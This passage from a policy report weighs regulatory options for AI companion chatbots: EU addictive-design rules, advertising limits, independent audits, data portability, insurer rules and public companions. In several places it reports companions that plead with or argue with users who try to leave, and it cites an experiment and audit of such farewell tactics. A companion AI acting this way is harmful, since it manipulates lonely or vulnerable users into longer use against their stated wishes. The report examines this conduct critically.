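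Goutbeek also proposes making these systems easier to study. European researchers who want to test a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients must treat it as a medical device, which requires registration and approval, even though the same patients can use it freely at home. An exemption for research would cost little and could produce some of the missing evidence about harm.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

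On 11 November, the European Commission announced its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and a recent one on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

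Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, describes these interactions as involving AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong use. Companies would mainly have to let users switch such features off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal advises the digital rights group EDRi, which wanted stronger rules.

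An off switch works less well for a companion's simulated affection than for video autoplay, because users who turn off the affection may lose what they came for. The most dependent users would also be the least likely to turn it off. Turning off specific tactics by default, such as pleas at the end of a conversation, would make more sense, since people who enjoy a companion's warmth would lose very little.

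Other parts of the proposal may do more for companion users. They would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and prohibit ten practices outright. One of these practices is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, which could plausibly cover a companion that keeps arguing after the user has said goodbye. Regulators would not have to show significant harm, as they must under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that in some cases the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

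The proposal's test for vulnerable consumers includes people whose circumstances are serious enough to impair their judgement. A recent widow might qualify, but someone who is only lonely might not. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that companies can infer loneliness or exhaustion from a person's behaviour and adapt to it, so a user's vulnerability may change from one evening to the next.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects the whole category of addictive design. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe books and television. This is a serious objection to restricting warmth or long conversations in general, but a much weaker one to restricting manipulative farewells, because an experiment showed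 that they kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. A regulator can stop a company from obstructing customers who want to leave, even if those customers have no diagnosable disorder.

### Advertising in emotional conversations

In an April 2026 paper, Goutbeek proposed tighter limits on advertising than the Commission later did. Under his proposal, a company's chatbot could not carry advertisements unless the company showed that it neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy.

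Part of the burden of the restriction would fall on people who rely on free versions. Goutbeek replies that health services should test and provide any chatbot with real medical benefits, and that people lose little if a free chatbot without such benefits disappears. But a conversation that relieves loneliness for an evening has some value even if it isn't medical treatment, and health services may take years to approve a chatbot. The restriction would also remove advertising that pays for free help with homework and recipes.

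A more targeted law could make every company follow OpenAI's policy of keeping advertisements out of emotional conversations, and forbid companies to use those conversations to choose advertisements shown elsewhere. Regulators would have to check how reliably each company's software recognised such conversations, but free access could continue.

The Commission's proposal would bar companies from targeting advertisements through profiling based on especially sensitive data, including health data, or when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. This would give some protection to a man who tells a chatbot that he has depression, but perhaps none if he says only that he has no friends. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising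 doesn't contain one.

As a fallback, Goutbeek suggests banning paid influence inside a chatbot's answers. No major company was selling such influence when he wrote, so none would lose revenue. The ban would protect people from hidden persuasion, though it would not make a companion easier to leave.

Limits on advertising would not affect apps that rely on subscriptions. Goutbeek considers subscriptions broadly aligned with users' interests, but a company still profits when its customers feel unable to cancel.

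### Tests and audits by outsiders

Anyone who can use a chatbot can test some of its behaviour, as the audit of farewell messages showed. Goutbeek wants an independent body modelled on Euro NCAP to do this continually. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars since 1997 and publishes star ratings. It can't ban a car, but demand for the Rover 100 collapsed after it received one star, and the manufacturer stopped producing it. In real crashes, the proportion of serious injuries was 23 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, though other differences between the cars may explain part of this.

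Testers of AI companions would pose as users and hold long conversations in several languages. They would score how each chatbot responded to a crisis, how much it flattered users, and what it did when they tried to leave. Goutbeek also wants the law to stop companies from blocking such tests through technical barriers or their terms of service. Because a company can change a chatbot overnight, testers would have to repeat the tests far more often than Euro NCAP does.

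Fathom's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots* proposes a similar system for the United States. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, would have governments set goals and license expert bodies to design the tests. One goal might be that a companion must not measurably increase dependence over time. Fathom acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure this, but argues that setting the goal would create pressure to develop one.

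A licensed body could settle for a weak questionnaire to measure dependence, especially if companies chose and paid their own verifiers. Starting with the chatbot's behaviour would be easier, because a regulator can prohibit a companion from pleading with users to stay without first knowing how many of them the pleas make dependent.

Tests with simulated users can't show what happens to real people over months, so auditors would also need companies' records. They could check a company's own estimate of dependence against a sample of its users' conversations. But this would expose some of the most private things people write. Auditors could limit this exposure by running most analyses on the company's computers, taking away only totals, and asking users' permission before anyone read their conversations.

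The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data. Goutbeek explains that a standalone chatbot doesn't fit easily under that law, which lawmakers wrote for services that spread users' content to the public. In April 2026, the Commission was assessing whether to apply the law's strictest rules to ChatGPT's search feature, which had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Even if it did, the rules would cover searches and not the conversations in which people become attached.

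### Notice, export and continuity

Fraser and colleagues want companies to introduce restrictions on companions gradually and with adequate notice. A fixed notice period could delay an urgent repair, so the rule should let companies act immediately against a serious danger and explain afterwards. Regulators would also have to define what counts as a major change, because users can experience even a technical improvement as a loss. Notice gives people time to save conversations and find other support, but it doesn't remove the grief, as the protests after GPT-4o's retirement showed.

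Goutbeek proposes that companies let users move their data to another service and plan for how each companion will be discontinued. He argues that simpler transfers would reduce harm to users, encourage competition and make it easier to withdraw an unsafe model. EU law already gives people a right to much of their data, but a file of old messages is of little use unless another service can read it. A rule could require a common format for conversations, memories and character descriptions.

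A companion moved to another model can still seem like a stranger, and the move could take a dependent person to a less careful company. These risks justify testing the companies that receive the data, but not preventing people from leaving their current company.

Data portability would not keep a service running if its owner went bankrupt. Businesses that depend on specialised software sometimes protect themselves through escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the program and releases it if the supplier fails. By analogy, a third party could hold a companion's model and instructions, and a reserve fund could pay another operator to run the service for a few months while users adjusted. If computing cost $2 a month per user, three months for 100,000 users would come to $600,000 before staff costs.

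A small company might struggle to set aside that much money, and nobody should keep a harmful chatbot running just because its owner has failed. The case for escrow is strongest when a chatbot is part of someone's treatment. A health service or an insurer could require it by contract, without waiting for a new law.

### Rules for insurers and other payers

An insurer can use even an honest, well-designed chatbot to displace a therapist. The following five possible rules are inferred from insurers' incentives, though several have a partial precedent.

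Regulators could exclude chatbots when they count the clinicians in an insurer's network. California's 2026 measure already has this effect for counselling professionals. Insurers in rural areas with too few therapists could still count licensed clinicians who work by video, and list a chatbot separately as an extra. The rule would be inexpensive, but it would achieve little unless regulators also checked that listed clinicians had appointments available.

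The law could give insurance members a right to see a human clinician within a set time and at the usual charge, whatever digital tools their insurer offers. This right alone wouldn't increase the supply of therapists. It would be more effective if an insurer that missed the deadline had to pay for a clinician outside its network, as California already requires for mental health care. That requirement would probably raise premiums, but it would also give insurers a reason to recruit more clinicians.

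A third rule would stop insurers from making members try a chatbot before seeing a therapist. Insurers could still recommend an app or give it away, even if they object that the rule would waste therapists' time on people with mild symptoms. A state that allows a compulsory trial could limit it to mild symptoms and end it after four weeks without improvement. Truthdig reports that Delaware has banned insurers from requiring prior authorisation for mental health care, which would remove one way of enforcing a chatbot-first policy.

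An insurer that pays for a chatbot might also learn what members tell it. If a woman mentions that she feels much better, her insurer could use that to question her next ten therapy sessions. This concern is realistic because United's ALERT system used clinical data to decide which patients' therapy to question. Human therapists are also asked for patient information. A Missouri counsellor told Truthdig that Alma, a company that handles billing for therapists, required them to upload all their notes without explaining how it would use the notes.

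US privacy law gives extra protection to a therapist's separate notes on what a patient said, and insurers generally can't make payment depend on seeing them. A chatbot's transcripts may not qualify, because no therapist wrote them. A fourth rule could give transcripts the same protection and forbid insurers to use them in coverage decisions. Insurers need some records to detect fraud and pay for results, but dates of use and questionnaire scores would usually be enough.

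Finally, regulators could require insurers to publish how many members looked for a therapist, how many saw one, how long they waited and how chatbot users' symptoms changed. Regulators would have to adjust the results for how ill members were, as Medicare intends to do for ACCESS, or an insurer with healthier members would look better than it was. Publishing these figures could reveal a shrinking network of therapists even if the insurer never denied a claim. Medicare could also improve the incentives it gives companies by no longer cutting a company's payment when patients start seeing an outside clinician.

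### Public companions and more therapists

Restrictions on chatbots don't help someone who has no other support. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) reports that the UK Council for Psychotherapy, a professional body for therapists, wants governments to invest in public AI companions to relieve health services. The article cites figures showing 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for NHS mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 for planned physical care. The British government has planned its own "AI companion", but Muldoon and Mullally describe it as a system for helping people with tasks such as filling in forms and looking for work.

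A public companion would have no subscriptions or advertisements to sell. But it would still be available at all hours, and people could find it just as hard to give up. A government that pays for therapy, like an insurer, would also save money if people used the companion instead. Some people would be reluctant to tell a state-run system about drug use or their immigration status.

A charity could run the service on an open-weight model, and the law could forbid it to share conversations with public bodies. That would do more to address worries about surveillance than worries about substitution. Before expanding the service, a government could test it with people on a therapy waiting list to see whether it led them to give up their appointments.

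Training and paying more therapists would reduce the shortage directly but cost much more than ACCESS. At Medicare's rate of roughly $100 a session, sixteen sessions for each of 1,000 patients would cost $1.6 million, while ACCESS pays at most $180,000 for the same number of people in their first year. Training would also take time, but not all the therapists need to be psychologists. Since 2008, England has trained workers to guide people with mild depression or anxiety through self-help, and their training takes about a year.

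The more expensive treatment has far better evidence behind it. A government could use trained workers for mild problems, keep psychologists for the more seriously ill, and offer chatbots to those who prefer them. This would take longer than buying everyone an app, but it would give patients a real choice.

### What the public supports

In a January 2026 Fathom poll, 76 percent of Americans polled supported preventing users from developing an unhealthy emotional bond with an AI tool. Forty-seven percent supported this strongly, more than strongly supported any other safeguard in the poll. In a later Fathom poll, 86 percent said that AI companions designed for emotional connection should be restricted or clearly labelled.

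These questions are easy to agree with. Few people would defend a bond already described as unhealthy, and the 86 percent includes people who want only a label. A more useful figure is the 59 percent who still supported restrictions when told that lonely or isolated people might lose access. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, also found that 77 percent favoured it even if it slowed innovation.

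In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off by default. This figure leaves out people who opposed any action, and consultation respondents are not a random sample of the public. Neither this result nor Fathom's figures show whether people would accept higher premiums in return for a right to see a human clinician.

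### The options compared

| Option | Harm it would reduce | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Exploitation of attachment that no specific rule covers | Uncertain liability for companies | Manipulative replies are documented; lasting harm from ordinary design is not |
| Off switches, or manipulative tactics off by default | Conversations that are hard to leave | Low | An experiment supports limits on farewell tactics, but not on warmth in general |
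| Limits on advertising | Profit from emotional disclosure | Less money for free versions | The incentive is plausible; its effect on dependence is unknown |
| Independent tests and audits | Hidden manipulation and unsafe replies | Repeated testing and protection of privacy | Outsiders have already audited farewells; car ratings are an encouraging comparison |
| Notice before major changes | Sudden loss of a companion | Slower updates | Distress is well documented; the benefit of notice is uncertain |
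| Export of memories and conversations | Loss of history; difficulty switching | Low | Users' experiences of moving are mixed |
| Continuity arrangements | Loss of a service when its owner fails | A reserve fund and a substitute operator | An inference from business software |
| No chatbots in network counts | A disguised shortage of therapists | Low | Mostly preventive; California has a partial precedent |
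| Right to a human clinician | Unwanted substitution | High | No trial shows that a chatbot matches a full course of therapy |
| Ban on chatbot-first rules | Delayed treatment | More therapy for people with mild symptoms | Strongest for severe illness; weaker for mild symptoms |
| Separation of therapy records from coverage decisions | Use of private disclosures to limit care | Low to moderate | United used clinical data to question therapy |
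| Publication of outcomes | Unnoticed loss of human care | Data collection and adjustment for illness | ACCESS will provide an early test |
| Public companions | Commercial pressure; lack of support | Development, computing and supervision | Companions can relieve loneliness briefly; public ownership would not prevent dependence |
| More human therapists | The shortage that makes substitution attractive | Highest | Many trials support human therapy |
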